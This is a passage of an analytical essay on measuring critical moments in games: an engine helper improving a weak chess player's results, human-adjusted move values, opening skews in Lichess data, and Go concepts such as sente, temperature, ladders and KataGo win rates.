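Suppose, with invented figures, that at move 25 White's expected score without help is 0.48. The helper's move would raise it to 0.66, so U is 0.18. If V∞ is 0.12 and the margin is 0.02, the helper steps in because 0.18 is more than their sum, 0.14. Waiting would give White an expected score of 0.60. Under the threshold rule, the helper would have waited, since 0.18 is below 0.205.

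At move 10, the two rules could disagree in the opposite direction. If U is 0.22 and V∞ is 0.25, the threshold rule uses its replacement, but the waiting rule waits for a better opportunity. None of Keren's rules that choose when to use the replacement selected any of the first five moves.

To estimate V∞, Keren trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 100,000 stored games. It uses the move number and the recent values of weak and strong moves to predict the largest gain that will appear later in the game. Using the largest gain overestimates the value of waiting, because the helper can't know that an opportunity is the largest until the game is over.

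For example, suppose two opportunities remain, and each is equally likely to be worth 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. The larger of the two averages 0.244. But a helper who has to decide on the first before seeing the second can do no better than accept 0.3 and otherwise wait for the second, which averages 0.2. This gives

$$\frac{1}{3}(0.3) + \frac{2}{3}(0.2) \approx 0.233$$

A gain of 0.24 now is therefore worth taking, although comparing it with 0.244 suggests waiting. A slightly negative θ₁ would correct this. Keren tried margins from −0.1 to 0.3 but doesn't report which worked best.

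When the helper has two replacements, using the first changes the value of the second. The helper should therefore compare White's expected score if it helps now and has one replacement left to White's expected score if it waits and keeps both. (The paper defines its value function for one replacement as a gain, but its formula for two makes sense only if that function includes White's existing expected score.) The model also has to judge positions that are unusually good for a 1500-rated player, which were rare in its training games. Two replacements under this rule still scored 0.822, close to the 0.838 that the threshold rule reached with three.

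Keren argues that the method beats the threshold rule because it estimates the effect on the final result directly. But the adjusted evaluations also predict the final result, so if they were perfect, the threshold rule would already be using U. Much of the difference may instead come from the allowance for later opportunities. Testing a threshold that falls as the game goes on would help separate the two explanations.

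### Hindsight and luck

Keren also tried giving the helper some knowledge of the future. Whenever the helper replaced a move under the waiting rule, Keren also played out a second version of the game without that replacement, in which the helper stepped in at the next opportunity that met the rule. Counting only the better of the two results raised White's average from 0.705 to 0.743. Keren takes this as a sign that a better rule could gain more by choosing between the first opportunity and the next.

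Keeping the better of two uncertain results raises the average score even when neither choice is better. Suppose White wins 65.5 per cent of games after a move is replaced, draws 10 per cent and loses 24.5 per cent. Counting a draw as half a point, White's average score is 0.705. If each game is played out twice independently from the same position and only the better result is kept, the average rises to 0.91, even though the helper's decisions are no better.

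The reported increase is much smaller than that, perhaps because a second opportunity arose in only a minority of games or because the two versions usually ended the same way. Luck alone could produce an increase of 0.038, so 0.743 is not good evidence of what a better rule could score. A fair comparison would continue the game twice after the *same* replacement and keep the better result. Only an increase larger than the one this produces would show a benefit from choosing between the two moments.

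In *Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents*, Admoni, Ziser and colleagues (2026) examine this effect in computer games where chance affects what happens after an action. They save the game, let a program with a fixed policy play on from that point several times, and resume from the end of the best attempt. In the medium version of Craftax, a survival game, this raised the program's total reward by 12.8 per cent.

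Most of that gain came from keeping lucky outcomes. With the stronger of two programs, all the attempts began with the same action in 84.9 per cent of cases, so there was often no better first action to select. When Admoni and colleagues used the same random events for every attempt, the differences between attempts shrank substantially. They recommend that researchers report whether such gains come from better actions or better luck.

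They also found that extra attempts help only where the outcomes differ. If three attempts at a stretch of the game earn 2, 5 and 3 points, selecting among them can add at most 1.67 points, the difference between the best and the average. In the easy version of Craftax, the attempts barely differed, and making them three times as often brought no benefit. In the hard version, selecting the best attempt lowered the total reward by 3.9 per cent, perhaps because a stretch that earned slightly more could leave the program in a worse position afterwards.

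Choosing when to call for extra attempts also saved effort in Craftax. A model that predicted where the attempts would differ kept 69 per cent of the gain from regular timing with 48 per cent as many calls, or about 1.4 times as much gain per call. Timing brought a far larger improvement in Keren's chess games, but the comparison is loose because the chess helper supplies a much stronger player's move, whereas the Craftax program only gets more attempts with its own policy.

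### How much of an advantage the players keep

After the helper has improved White's position, a 1500-rated player still has to win the game. Keren compared how well engines and people do this from positions of similar strength. Keren averaged White's final results over every position in which White's adjusted estimate reached a minimum expected score, and repeated this for various minimums and move numbers. People scored about 0.08 less than the engines on average, and the difference was greater for later positions and larger advantages.

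Keren attributes the difference to miscalculation, time pressure and imperfect endgame technique, which lose part of the advantage that a steadier player would have kept. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engines average 0.75 from a group of positions, as the adjusted estimate predicts, but people average only 0.65. The positions were worth 0.65 to those people, so the adjusted estimate was 0.10 too high for them.

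If White's expected score from a level position is 0.5 in both kinds of game, a replacement move that takes White from there to a position in this invented group raises that score by 0.25 in an engine game but only 0.15 in a game between people.

Keren suggests subtracting the average difference of 0.08 from the engine results to estimate the effect of cheating in games between people. A single replacement under the waiting rule would then give White about 0.625 instead of 0.705.

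That correction may be too large, because it comes from positions where White was ahead, while White's average also includes games where White was behind. Human opponents would fail to win some of those games, which would raise White's score. Keren calls the engine results an upper bound, but people may make more serious mistakes than a weakened Stockfish does, which would give the helper more to correct.

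Stockfish's documentation warns that ratings calculated against different groups of opponents are hard to compare, so the engine's 1500 setting may not match a person rated 1500. Tests on human games would show how large the effect is, but tuning the rules takes a very large number of games.

### Why helpful and harmful moments differ

Keren's experiment measures only what White gains from better moves. The simulation sets the difference to zero when the strong move has the lower value. An altered move often does the most harm in positions where it does the least good.

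The helper can improve White's result only when White would otherwise have made a worse move. A harmful alteration costs the most when White would have found a good move that has no adequate substitute. If $a^*$ is the best move and $a^-$ the worst, the possible gain and the possible loss add up to the difference between them:

$$\bigl[Q(s,a^*) - V(s)\bigr] + \bigl[V(s) - Q(s,a^-)\bigr] = Q(s,a^*) - Q(s,a^-)$$

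The more often White finds the best move, the closer V(s) is to $Q(s,a^*)$, so replacing White's move with the best one gains less and replacing it with a bad one loses more.

The table is for a position with one good move, where every other move lowers White's expected score by 0.25. It shows how the two effects change with the probability that White finds the good move.

| Chance that White finds the good move | Gain from always playing it | Loss from never playing it | Standard deviation |
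|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 0.001 | 0.249 | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.025 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The top row could be an obvious recapture. Keren's helper would ignore it, but it would be an excellent time to interfere for someone who wanted White to lose. In the bottom row, White usually misses the good move, so preventing it changes little, but pointing it out gains almost the full 0.25.

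Importance advising would treat all four cases alike, because the difference between the best and worst moves is 0.25 in each. Mistake correcting would distinguish between them, since the student in the top row almost never needs correcting.

The last column uses a measure from *CARL* (2025), a paper on training AI agents that answer questions by searching the web. The paper defines how critical a state is as the standard deviation of the final outcome over the actions the agent might take there, assuming that it chooses its most probable action from then on. The second and fourth rows have the same value on this measure, although help is nine times as valuable in the fourth and harm does nine times as much damage in the second. The value is also low in the top row, where interference would do the most damage. The standard deviation reflects how much the result varies with the player's own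 choices, so it can be low even when forcing a move that the player would almost never choose would be dangerous.

Harm may also depend less on timing than help does. There is nearly always a way to give away the queen, so someone choosing the worst move could do serious damage at almost any point before the game is decided. The helper has to wait until White is about to make a mistake.

Giving the helper to Black would lower White's score, but it wouldn't measure this kind of harm, because the helper would correct Black's mistakes and leave White's moves the same. A better test would reverse Keren's design by inserting one 1500-level move into games between two strong engines. U would then be the drop in the final score from inserting the move now, and V∞ the largest drop expected later. If the inserted move always came from the weaker engine, inserting it at an obvious recapture would do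 little harm, because that engine would usually find the recapture too. The insertion would do the most harm where the strong engine finds an only move that the weaker engine tends to miss.

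## The same advice for players of different strength

Keren's helper uses evaluations adjusted to weaker players, because an engine's top-rated move can be a poor choice for the person who has to play on from it. Suppose White can either exchange queens, which leads to a simple draw, or sacrifice a knight. The sacrifice wins if White finds one difficult move two turns later and loses otherwise, so its expected score equals White's chance of finding that move.

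| Chance of finding the difficult move | Score after the sacrifice | Score after the exchange | Cost of exchanging instead of sacrificing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 100% (perfect play) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An ideal engine would give every player the advice in the last row. But the choice makes no difference to a player who finds the difficult move half the time, so the position isn't critical for that player. It is critical for the weakest player, who would make a mistake by following the engine's recommendation.

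The opponent matters too, as in the scholar's mate example. If the opponent fails to punish half of White's misses and those games end in draws, choosing the sacrifice lowers the weakest player's expected score by 0.10 instead of 0.30.

Barthelemy concludes in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* that engine recommendations often depend on sequences of moves that most players, especially non-experts, can't follow.

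### Choosing a move for the player who will continue

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) estimate what each move is worth to players of a given rating. They further trained an existing Leela Chess Zero network on 256 million positions from fast Lichess games, drawing equally on players at every level from 400 to 2800. Given a position and a rating, the network outputs the probability that a player of that rating would choose each move, and the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

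Narayanan and colleagues use the predicted results to estimate $Q_H(s,a)$, the expected score of move $a$ in position $s$ when people of that rating play the rest of the game. As in Keren's threshold rule, the gain from replacing a move is the new move's advantage, but here it is measured under a human policy. Their *Valuemax* strategy chooses the move with the highest $Q_H$. If the estimates were exact, no other single replacement in that position could have a higher expected score, so the experiments mainly test whether the estimates are accurate enough.

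They drew 100,000 random positions from games at each of five ratings: 800, 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400. In each position they compared the move the person had played, Stockfish's choice and the Valuemax move. After each move, the network played 64 games to the end, choosing moves for both sides at the original player's rating.

Valuemax scored higher than both alternatives at every rating. Its lead over Stockfish's choice fell from more than 2 percentage points at a rating of 800 to about 0.3 at 2400. Narayanan and colleagues expected the lead to shrink, because stronger players play closer to the perfect follow-up that Stockfish assumes.

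These differences are small, partly because the positions were random and many were probably quiet. Like the results of Keren's random replacements, they provide little evidence of what a well-timed move could achieve.

The simulation also can't show that the estimates are right for people, because the same network chooses the Valuemax move and then plays both sides. If it underestimates how often 800-rated players find a certain follow-up, Valuemax will avoid positions that need it, and the simulated players will miss it more often than real players do. The check is only partly circular, because the network learned its result predictions from real games and the continuations use its move predictions, but the two sets of predictions could share the same errors.

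### Why Stockfish's choices win when many moves change

In a second experiment, the network played whole games, and a helper replaced the player's move whenever the estimated gain exceeded a threshold. Lower thresholds produced more replacements. Narayanan and colleagues ran 2,560 games for each combination of rating, threshold and strategy.

Valuemax did better than Stockfish when the helper replaced few moves, but Stockfish did better at every rating once replacements became frequent enough. For 800-rated players, Valuemax stayed ahead with up to half of the moves replaced, but for 2400-rated players, only up to about 5 per cent.

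The reason is that $Q_H$ assumes that the player will make all the later moves. In the invented example, let p be White's chance of finding the difficult move. Suppose a helper also replaces each later move with probability r and always finds the difficult one. White then plays it with probability

$$r + (1-r)\,p$$

The sacrifice becomes the better choice when this exceeds 0.5, which happens when

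$$r > \frac{0.5-p}{1-p}$$

If p is 0.2, the helper has to replace more than 37.5 per cent of later moves before the sacrifice is worth playing. If p is 0.45, about 9 per cent is enough. A stronger player needs less help to make the engine's move work, which fits the much earlier crossover at 2400.

When the helper replaces every move, the player's own weaknesses no longer matter, but Valuemax still chooses positions that suit an 800-rated player. It also appears to use the network's immediate prediction for each position, whereas Stockfish searches many moves ahead.

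*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) reports a related result from chess variants in which a strong program and a weak one play on the same team. Programs designed to suit weaker partners did better there than a state-of-the-art engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

The positions where help is most useful also seem to differ with the player's rating. Narayanan and colleagues examined games in which the helper replaced about 5 per cent of moves. For 800-rated players, an exposed enemy king was 18.6 percentage points more common in positions where the helper stepped in than in the others. The difference was 7.4 points at 1200 and no more than 5.4 at higher ratings. They suggest that weak players need help finishing an attack, while strong players already know how to deliver mate. This is only a correlation, so other features of these positions could explain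 the differences.

### A test with 20 players

Narayanan and colleagues then recruited 20 people through local chess clubs. Seven had ratings from 800 to 1600, six from 1600 to 2000 and seven from 2000 to 2400. Each person played 30 games against the network, with ten starting just after a human move, ten after Stockfish's choice and ten after the Valuemax move. They had three minutes per game plus two seconds per move.

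Participants rated below 2000 did significantly better after Valuemax moves than after either alternative. In the lowest-rated group, the differences exceeded 35 percentage points. In the highest-rated group, Valuemax had no advantage over Stockfish.

The researchers had selected positions where the model predicted that Valuemax would gain at least 20 percentage points over both Stockfish's choice and the player's usual play. In random positions, Valuemax's simulated lead over Stockfish was at most about 2.5 points. The test shows that some large predicted gains are real, but not how much a typical player would gain from Valuemax's advice. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that measuring this in ordinary positions could take tens of thousands of games.

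Selecting positions with large predicted gains also tends to select predictions that are too high, which could explain part of the missing advantage in the top group. Another possible reason is that the network underestimates strong players, who may calculate a follow-up that it would miss. Narayanan and colleagues note that earlier researchers also found strong human play especially hard to model.

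The opposite may have happened in the lowest group, where participants apparently handled Stockfish's moves worse than the network did. Models of human play tend to predict too few blunders, which would make a demanding move look safer than it is.

These explanations are tentative because the groups were small. With seven participants, each kind of move started 70 games, so the difference between two average scores has a margin of error of roughly 16 percentage points, even if the games are independent. The result for the top group is compatible with a true Valuemax lead of 10 points.

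The test may also have put the human moves at a disadvantage. Someone who chooses a move usually has an idea of what to do next, but the participants had to continue from a move they hadn't chosen. This is realistic for advice from an engine, but less so for a player's own move.

### Does the best opening depend on strength?

Players often assume that some openings suit beginners and others suit experts. In *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this idea with 17,400 games between copies of Stockfish at three reduced strengths. They made White start with one of ten first moves, or made Black answer 1.e4 with one of ten replies.

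Flick and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the differences between openings depended on players' strength. White won most often with 1.e4 at the lowest strength, 1.d4 at the middle one and 1.Nf3 at the highest, but this is not good evidence that players should change openings as they improve. Across the White and Black rankings, two of the leading openings were ahead by only one game.

Each opening had 290 games at each strength, so each win rate has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. A difference of 2 points, like the one between Valuemax and Stockfish at 800, would be almost impossible to detect. Even if strength changed one opening's relative win rate by 12 points, the main test would detect the effect only about 39 per cent of the time. The study therefore leaves open whether the best opening depends on strength. It also used weakened engines, whose mistakes differ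 from those of people.

### Level positions with uneven results

Human games provide much larger samples. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Jesung Park examined 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish evaluated within 10 centipawns of zero. Lichess players reached these positions about 16.1 million times in October 2025, with each game counted once for every such position it reached.

For each position, Park took White's average score and subtracted the score predicted from the players' ratings and the time control. If the prediction was 0.52 and White averaged 0.57, the position had a skew of 0.05 in White's favour. This adjustment matters because one side of an opening may attract stronger players.

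Most skews were small, with a median of about 1.8 percentage points in one direction or the other. To check that they weren't noise, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between members of the same group. Park also compared positions within the same opening, so an advantage shared by the whole opening couldn't produce the result.

On average, a position whose skew was 1 point higher in the first group had a skew 0.69 points higher in the second. None of 1,000 random reshuffles produced a slope as large as 0.69. Measurement noise lowers the slope, and correcting for it gives a value close to 1. Skews from October also predicted those in June 2026 with a slope of 0.90, and the pattern held among accounts that were not in the October games.

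In 71 positions, the skew was at least 0.05 in the same direction in both groups. A skew of 0.05 is about what a player would gain from a 50-point rating advantage. Four positions reached 0.10, but two of them came from the same forced line.

Sharp openings such as the Englund Gambit had some of the largest skews, but some quiet positions had skews of 8 to 11 points. The move gap did not distinguish the 71 positions from the rest, so someone using it alone to find difficult positions could easily miss them.

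Players of different strengths often had trouble playing the same side of a position. Park measured the skews separately for games with average ratings below 1500, from 1500 to 1800 and above 1800. Any two of these groups agreed on the favoured side in 64 to 68 per cent of positions, even though each measurement was noisy. The average size of the skew fell only from 0.028 in the lowest group to 0.024 in the highest, and more frequent draws could explain the decrease. Much of the mismatch between engine evaluations and human results therefore isn't limited to beginners.

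The player on the worse-scoring side also tended to think longer. In the strongly skewed positions, that player averaged 4.2 seconds on the next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for a player on the better-scoring side. The player on the worse-scoring side may face harder decisions, or the opponent may know the opening better and be playing from memory.

Park's data can't separate these explanations. Players choose their openings, and those who enter a favourable line may have studied it. Someone who switches to that line on an engine's or a friend's advice might not gain the extra 5 points. Park plans to test this by assigning players to positions at random. The existing results come from a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and they cover common opening positions on one website, mostly in fast games.

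### Correcting an engine's estimate

Let D be the engine's estimate of the cost of an altered move, after converting its evaluations to expected scores. Let h(a) be the difference between what the actual players would average after move a and what the engine's evaluation predicts. Then

$$\text{cost} = D + h(a_0) - h(a')$$

If the engine overrates the player's chances by the same amount after both moves, the errors cancel, however large they are, and the difference D is still correct. This is one reason engine evaluations can be useful even for weak players.

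D overstates the loss when the normal move is harder for the player to follow up. In the invented example, D is 0.5 for exchanging queens instead of sacrificing the knight, but a player who finds the difficult move half the time actually loses nothing by exchanging. D also overstates the loss when the opponent is likely to miss the refutation of the altered move.

D can also understate the loss. Suppose a player can reach either of two positions that the engine rates as level, one with a skew of 0.05 in the player's favour and the other with the same skew against. D is about 0, but choosing the second position loses the player 0.10, if the skews come from the positions rather than from the people who usually choose them. On the Lichess curve, that is as much as losing 110 centipawns from equality.

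An unusually strong opponent can have the same effect in positions that look completely won. In *How To Use AI To Get Better At Chess*, Bram Cohen describes himself as a decent player and says he struggles to beat Leela Odds even with two extra rooks. The program is designed to beat people after starting with fewer pieces. Two rooks are worth about 1,000 centipawns, which corresponds to a 97.5 per cent chance of winning on the Lichess curve.

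On the curve, losing one of those rooks would lower White's chances by about 11 points, to 86.3 per cent. But if a player averaged 0.5 against Leela Odds with two extra rooks and 0.2 with one, losing a rook would lower the player's chances by 30 points. The curve would therefore understate how much the player needs the second rook against this opponent.

Predicting how much a move lowers a player's expected score in a particular game therefore requires a model of both players. Narayanan and colleagues gave both sides the same rating in their simulations, so they didn't measure how the best advice changes against a stronger or weaker opponent. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, a network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. Maia-3 predicts the human move 57.1 per cent of the time, compared with 52.0 per cent for its predecessor, Maia-2. However, a model that predicts most moves correctly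 can still give inaccurate expected scores if it predicts too few blunders.

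## Threats and ladders in Go: when a move must be answered

A Go player can often estimate roughly how much a move loses by counting. The board tends to divide into areas that barely affect one another, so the player can work out in points what a move is worth in each area and compare the results. In chess, the same estimate takes an engine and, ideally, a model of both players.

A group's *liberties* are the empty points next to it along the lines of the board. An *atari* is a move that leaves an enemy group with only one liberty, threatening to capture it on the next turn. A move is *sente* if the opponent's best reply is in the same area, which leaves the first player free to choose where to play next. It is *gote* if the opponent does not need to answer it and can play elsewhere. Many ataris are sente, but an opponent may prefer to lose the stones if a more valuable move is available.

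Two moves are *miai* if they are worth the same and each player will get one of them. For example, a player may be able to make a group safe by playing at either of two points. If the opponent plays at one, the player can respond at the other, so the player doesn't need to play at either yet. But once the opponent has taken one of the points, only the other saves the group, and the position is critical.

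### When to ignore a threat

Suppose Black makes a threat. If White doesn't answer, Black's next move there will leave White 20 points worse off than if White had answered. The largest move elsewhere is worth 12 points, meaning the final margin changes by 12 points depending on who plays it. White can either answer the threat or play the move elsewhere, and Black will then play in the other place.

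| Threat | Largest move elsewhere | Loss if White answers | Loss if White plays elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 12 points | 12 | 20 |
| 12 points | 20 points | 20 | 12 |

White should answer in the first case and ignore the threat in the second. The wrong choice costs 8 points either way. In general,

$$\text{cost of ignoring a threat} = \text{size of the threat} - \text{size of the largest move elsewhere}$$

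and a negative cost means that ignoring it is right. Smaller moves don't affect the comparison, because it will be White's turn again once each player has taken one of the two large ones. The rule is only approximate if one of those moves creates a new threat or if the areas affect each other. As the forum post *How to tell if a play or position is sente* points out, the same local position can be sente or gote depending on the rest of the board.

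Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, give an example in which Black can put two white stones in atari, but White gains more by playing elsewhere than by saving them. The atari is a mistake because White can ignore the threat. KataGo, a free Go program much stronger than any human, estimates Black's chance of winning at about 1 per cent after the atari, and at 50 per cent if Black plays at an important point elsewhere instead.

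Chen and colleagues collected 500 positions of this kind, called Z in the table below. They also made 1,000 pairs of positions, X and Y, that differ only in the location of one stone. In X, a certain move is an atari that the opponent has to answer. In Y, the relocated stone gives the threatened group an extra liberty, so the same move is no longer an atari. The table shows KataGo's average winning chances for the player to move.

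| Position | After the local move | After the large move elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| X: an atari that needs an answer | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Y: one stone relocated, no atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Z: an atari the opponent can ignore | 3.8% | 47.9% |

Playing the local move first lowers the player's winning chances by about 5 percentage points in X and by 44 in Y and Z. In X the opponent has to reply, so the player still gets the large move afterwards. In Y and Z the opponent takes the initiative. Chen and colleagues selected the positions to show these differences, so the averages don't measure how often an atari is a mistake in ordinary games.

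They used the positions to test LoGos, a language model trained to recommend and explain Go moves, after training it further on Go terms and commentary. It correctly recognised that the move was an atari in X and that it wasn't in Y in only 14.6 per cent of the pairs. It also tended to favour moves it had labelled as ataris. In Z, it preferred the atari in 73 per cent of the clear comparisons where it had used that label, but in 26 per cent of those where it hadn't. Those percentages come from only about 45 positions, because LoGos usually gave both moves similar verdicts. Still, a player with this habit would often choose the losing move in Z.

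### Counting a move whose follow-up needs an answer

A move's value also depends on the threat it makes. Suppose Black's local score is w if White plays first, m if Black plays first and White answers, and f if Black plays twice in a row. *When is a move sente?* (2025), a blog post on endgame counting, compares two ways to value Black's first move.

If White doesn't answer, either player may make the next move in the area, so its expected score is halfway between m and f. The two possible starts, a Black move and a White move, differ by one move for each side. Each move is therefore worth half the difference between their scores:

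$$\text{gote value} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{m+f}{2} - w\right)$$

If White answers, Black's move and White's reply cancel out. The only extra move is the one White makes by playing first, so the whole difference counts:

$$\text{sente value} = m - w$$

White decides whether to answer, so Black's move is worth the smaller of the two values. With w = 0 and m = 2, the result depends on f as follows.

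| Black's score after two moves in a row (f) | Gote value | Sente value | Black's move is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | gote |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | on the boundary |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2 | sente |

The move becomes sente when f − m is more than twice m − w, or equivalently, when the follow-up is worth more than the first move. This can be hard to judge by eye. In one position on the blog, White's possible scores are 0, 3 and 7. White's move isn't sente, because the follow-up adds only 4 points and would have to add more than 6, but the blogger's first instinct was that it was.

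Once a move is sente, a larger threat no longer changes its value. Raising f from 12 to 50 leaves Black's expected local score at 2, because White will answer in both cases. According to GoBase, a Go website, players normally count territory by assuming that each side gets its sente moves. But if White fails to answer and Black follows up, White loses 10 points locally when f is 12 and 48 when it is 50. Two positions can therefore have the same count even though a missed reply loses nearly five times as many points in one of them.

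The count already includes these exchanges, so a player often gains nothing by making one immediately. Saving one can help in a later *ko*, where the rule against endless recapture means a player must play elsewhere before recapturing, preferably with a threat that the opponent has to answer. Spight (2002), in *Go Thermography*, notes that Go players usually save their sente moves for this purpose. A player who uses one early may lose a later ko, even if the move loses no points at the time.

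### Temperature

Mathematicians who study games as sums of separate regions call the value of a move its *temperature*. Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe applied this idea to Go in their book *Mathematical Go*. In the forum thread *Temperature*, kvasir quotes their explanation that temperature estimates a move's value as half the traditional Japanese figure for a gote move. A gote move worth 20 points in the traditional count therefore has a temperature of 10, because playing it shifts the expected margin from the midpoint between the two possible results to one of them.

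*The Economist's View of Combinatorial Games* (Berlekamp, 1996) explains temperature with a fee, a fixed number of points that players must give their opponent each time they move. When the fee is low, both players want to move. A region's temperature is the fee at which playing there no longer gains anything.

This gives an exact version of the rule for threats. If the opponent's last move has made a region hotter than the current fee, the player answers there. Otherwise, the player moves in the hottest region, or passes if no region is as hot as the fee. Berlekamp proves that this strategy is optimal when players pay the fee. Ordinary Go has no fee, so players use the temperature of the rest of the board instead. In the earlier example, White answers a threat whose temperature is 10 when the hottest move elsewhere is 6.

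Temperature also measures the value of having the next move. Suppose only a stack of coupons remains, worth 4, 3.5, 3 and so on down to 0.5 points, and the players take turns taking the top one. The first player finishes 2 points ahead, half the value of the first coupon. Moving first rather than second therefore makes a difference of 4 points. In *Temperatures of games and coupons*, Berlekamp (2017) applies the same reasoning to the whole game. If the empty board has a temperature of about 13, moving first is worth about 6.5 points, which matches the compensation, or *komi*, that White receives in most professional tournaments. Black would then lose about 13 points by passing on the first move.

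A player usually loses much less by choosing the wrong move than by passing. Suppose four moves remain, none of them a threat, and each adds the number shown to the margin of whoever takes it. The table compares the player's final margin when both sides always take the largest remaining move with the margin when the player takes the second-largest first.

| Remaining moves | Margin with best play | Margin after starting with the second move listed | Cost |
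|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 6, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7, 6, 5, 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 20, 6, 5, 4 | 15 | −13 | 28 |

The loss is twice the difference between the two largest moves, because the player misses the larger one and the opponent gets it. In the first row, the two sixes are miai, so even starting with a 5 loses nothing, since each player then takes one of the sixes. In the last row, any move other than the 20 is a serious mistake. A position can have a high temperature without being critical. On a nearly empty board, for example, every move is large, but there are many to choose from.

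Professionals can misjudge temperatures too. In 1998, Jiang Zhujiu and Rui Naiwei, both of the highest rank, played a game in which either player could take a coupon instead of playing on the board. Late in the game, the top coupon was worth 4 points, while the hottest area on the board had a temperature of about 5. Whoever played there first would force the other to respond. Rui, playing White, took the coupon. Jiang then made two threats that Rui had to answer. One gained him 1 point and the other gained five-eighths of a point.

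Spight reports that White would have won by 2.5 points with best play from that position but lost by 0.5. Both players made other mistakes, so the coupon was not the only cause, but taking it lost 1.6 points, more than the margin of defeat. Berlekamp adds that the temperature was estimated during play at slightly under 4, which would make taking the coupon look correct. The more accurate figure came from several months of analysis by the two players and three experts in the mathematics of games.

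The same endgame also contained a miai. With best play, Black would later have chosen between a 3.5-point coupon and a 3.5-point move on the board, and White would have taken the other. Black's choice would not have changed the result.

### A ladder, step by step

The counting so far treats areas of the board as separate, but a *ladder* can make a fight in one corner depend on stones in the opposite corner. In a ladder, one player repeatedly puts a group in atari while the other keeps extending it by one stone.

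Points in Go are named like chess squares, but the columns run from A to T, without I. Suppose White has a stone on D4, and Black has stones on C4, D3 and E3. White's stone has two liberties, D5 and E4. If the rest of the board is empty, Black can capture the white stone as follows.

| Black's atari | White's escape | White's liberties afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | E4 | E5, F4 |
| F4 | E5 | E6, F5 |
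| E6 | F5 | F6, G5 |
| G5 | F6 | F7, G6 |

After each escape, White has two liberties, and Black fills one of them. The pattern repeats one column to the right and one row higher until White reaches T18, at the edge of the board. White's only remaining liberty is T19, and Black plays there to capture 30 stones.

Until the chase nears the edge, Black has two possible ataris at each turn, and only one works. If Black answers E4 with E5 instead of F4, White extends to F4 and has three liberties, enough to escape. By the measures used for chess, nearly every Black move in the ladder is critical. But the right move follows a simple pattern, so experienced players rarely miss it. It is much easier to misjudge, before the ladder starts, where it will end.

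Suppose White doesn't realise that the ladder works and tries to save the stone on D4. Each extension adds one white stone that Black will capture and one black stone to the wall around it. If those two intersections would otherwise have favoured neither player, each step loses White about 2 points. White therefore loses about 20 points by giving up after ten steps and about 58 by playing all 29. Black also gets a wall across the board, which is likely to be worth a lot.

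The number of points the first extension loses therefore depends on what White does next. It loses about 2 points if White immediately sees the problem and stops, but 58 if White is certain to run to the edge, including the losses from the later steps. An engine evaluation based on good play after each move would instead show a series of small losses, even though they all come from the same misreading.

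Now suppose White has a stone on Q16, in the opposite corner. The ladder runs normally for 23 ataris, until White extends to Q15 and connects to that stone. The group now has liberties at Q17, R15 and R16, so Black can't put it in atari with the next move. Players call a stone like this a *ladder breaker*. If this stone were on Q12 instead, it would be too far from the path to help, and Black would capture the whole group.

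When the ladder fails, Black is left with 23 chasing stones in two diagonal lines, with no two of them directly connected. A White move at F8, for example, puts the stones on F7 and G8 in atari at the same time, and Black can save only one. White had no time for this during the chase because every Black move was an atari. Both lines have similar weaknesses all along them, so each atari Black plays before noticing the ladder breaker adds another stone that White may be able to attack.

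In a set of problems in Pandanet's *Day Eight*, an online Go lesson, moving one distant white stone by a single line makes a working ladder fail. A choice between two such points early in a game can therefore decide a fight on the other side of the board many moves later, even though both points are worth about the same in their own corner.

White can also play a ladder breaker after Black has set up the ladder, preferably one that also threatens something in the far corner. If Black answers in the corner, White's stones escape. Black can instead fix the ladder and accept a loss in the corner, as Uberdude describes in *terminology*, a forum thread on ladders. The rule for threats applies here too, so if Black would lose 30 points from the escape and a second White move in the corner is worth 15, Black should capture. Pandanet recommends capturing in one such position, although White gets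 a good result in the corner by playing there twice in a row.

### Points and winning chances

A ladder that loses 58 points will decide almost any even game. The effect of a smaller loss depends on the score and how much of the game is left. KataGo estimates the final margin and the chance of winning separately. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) describes how KataGo learned to predict the winner, the margin and who will own each point. Its estimates are not exact. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that KataGo succeeded in 90.8 per cent of matches against a program that solves positions exactly.

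According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020), in *Derived metrics for the game of Go*, a move that loses one point might lower the winning chances by 5 percentage points early in a game but by 50 near the end. A simple model shows why. Let L be a player's lead, including komi, and σ (sigma) the typical amount by which the lead will still change. If those changes follow a normal distribution,

$$\text{chance of winning} = \Phi\left(\frac{L}{\sigma}\right)$$

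where Φ (phi) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. As the game goes on, σ shrinks, so the same difference in points has a larger effect when the score is close.

It also depends on the players. *PGD* (Gao, 2022) analysed 98,043 professional games from 1950 to 2021. Komi varied over that period, so KataGo's estimates for Black can be compared with the results professionals achieved.

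| Komi | KataGo's estimate for Black | Black's actual win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 56% | 53.2% |
| 6.5 | 48% | 50.4% |
| 7.5 | 39% | 46.9% |

An extra point for White lowers Black's chances by about 8.5 percentage points in KataGo's estimates but only about 3 in the professional results. In the model, these drops correspond to a σ at the start of a game of roughly 5 points for KataGo and 13 for professionals. The comparison is rough because different komis were common in different periods. But *Go players should not trust AI win rate* (Rendu, 2023) also found that people with a given lead win significantly less often than KataGo estimates, even at the highest professional rank.

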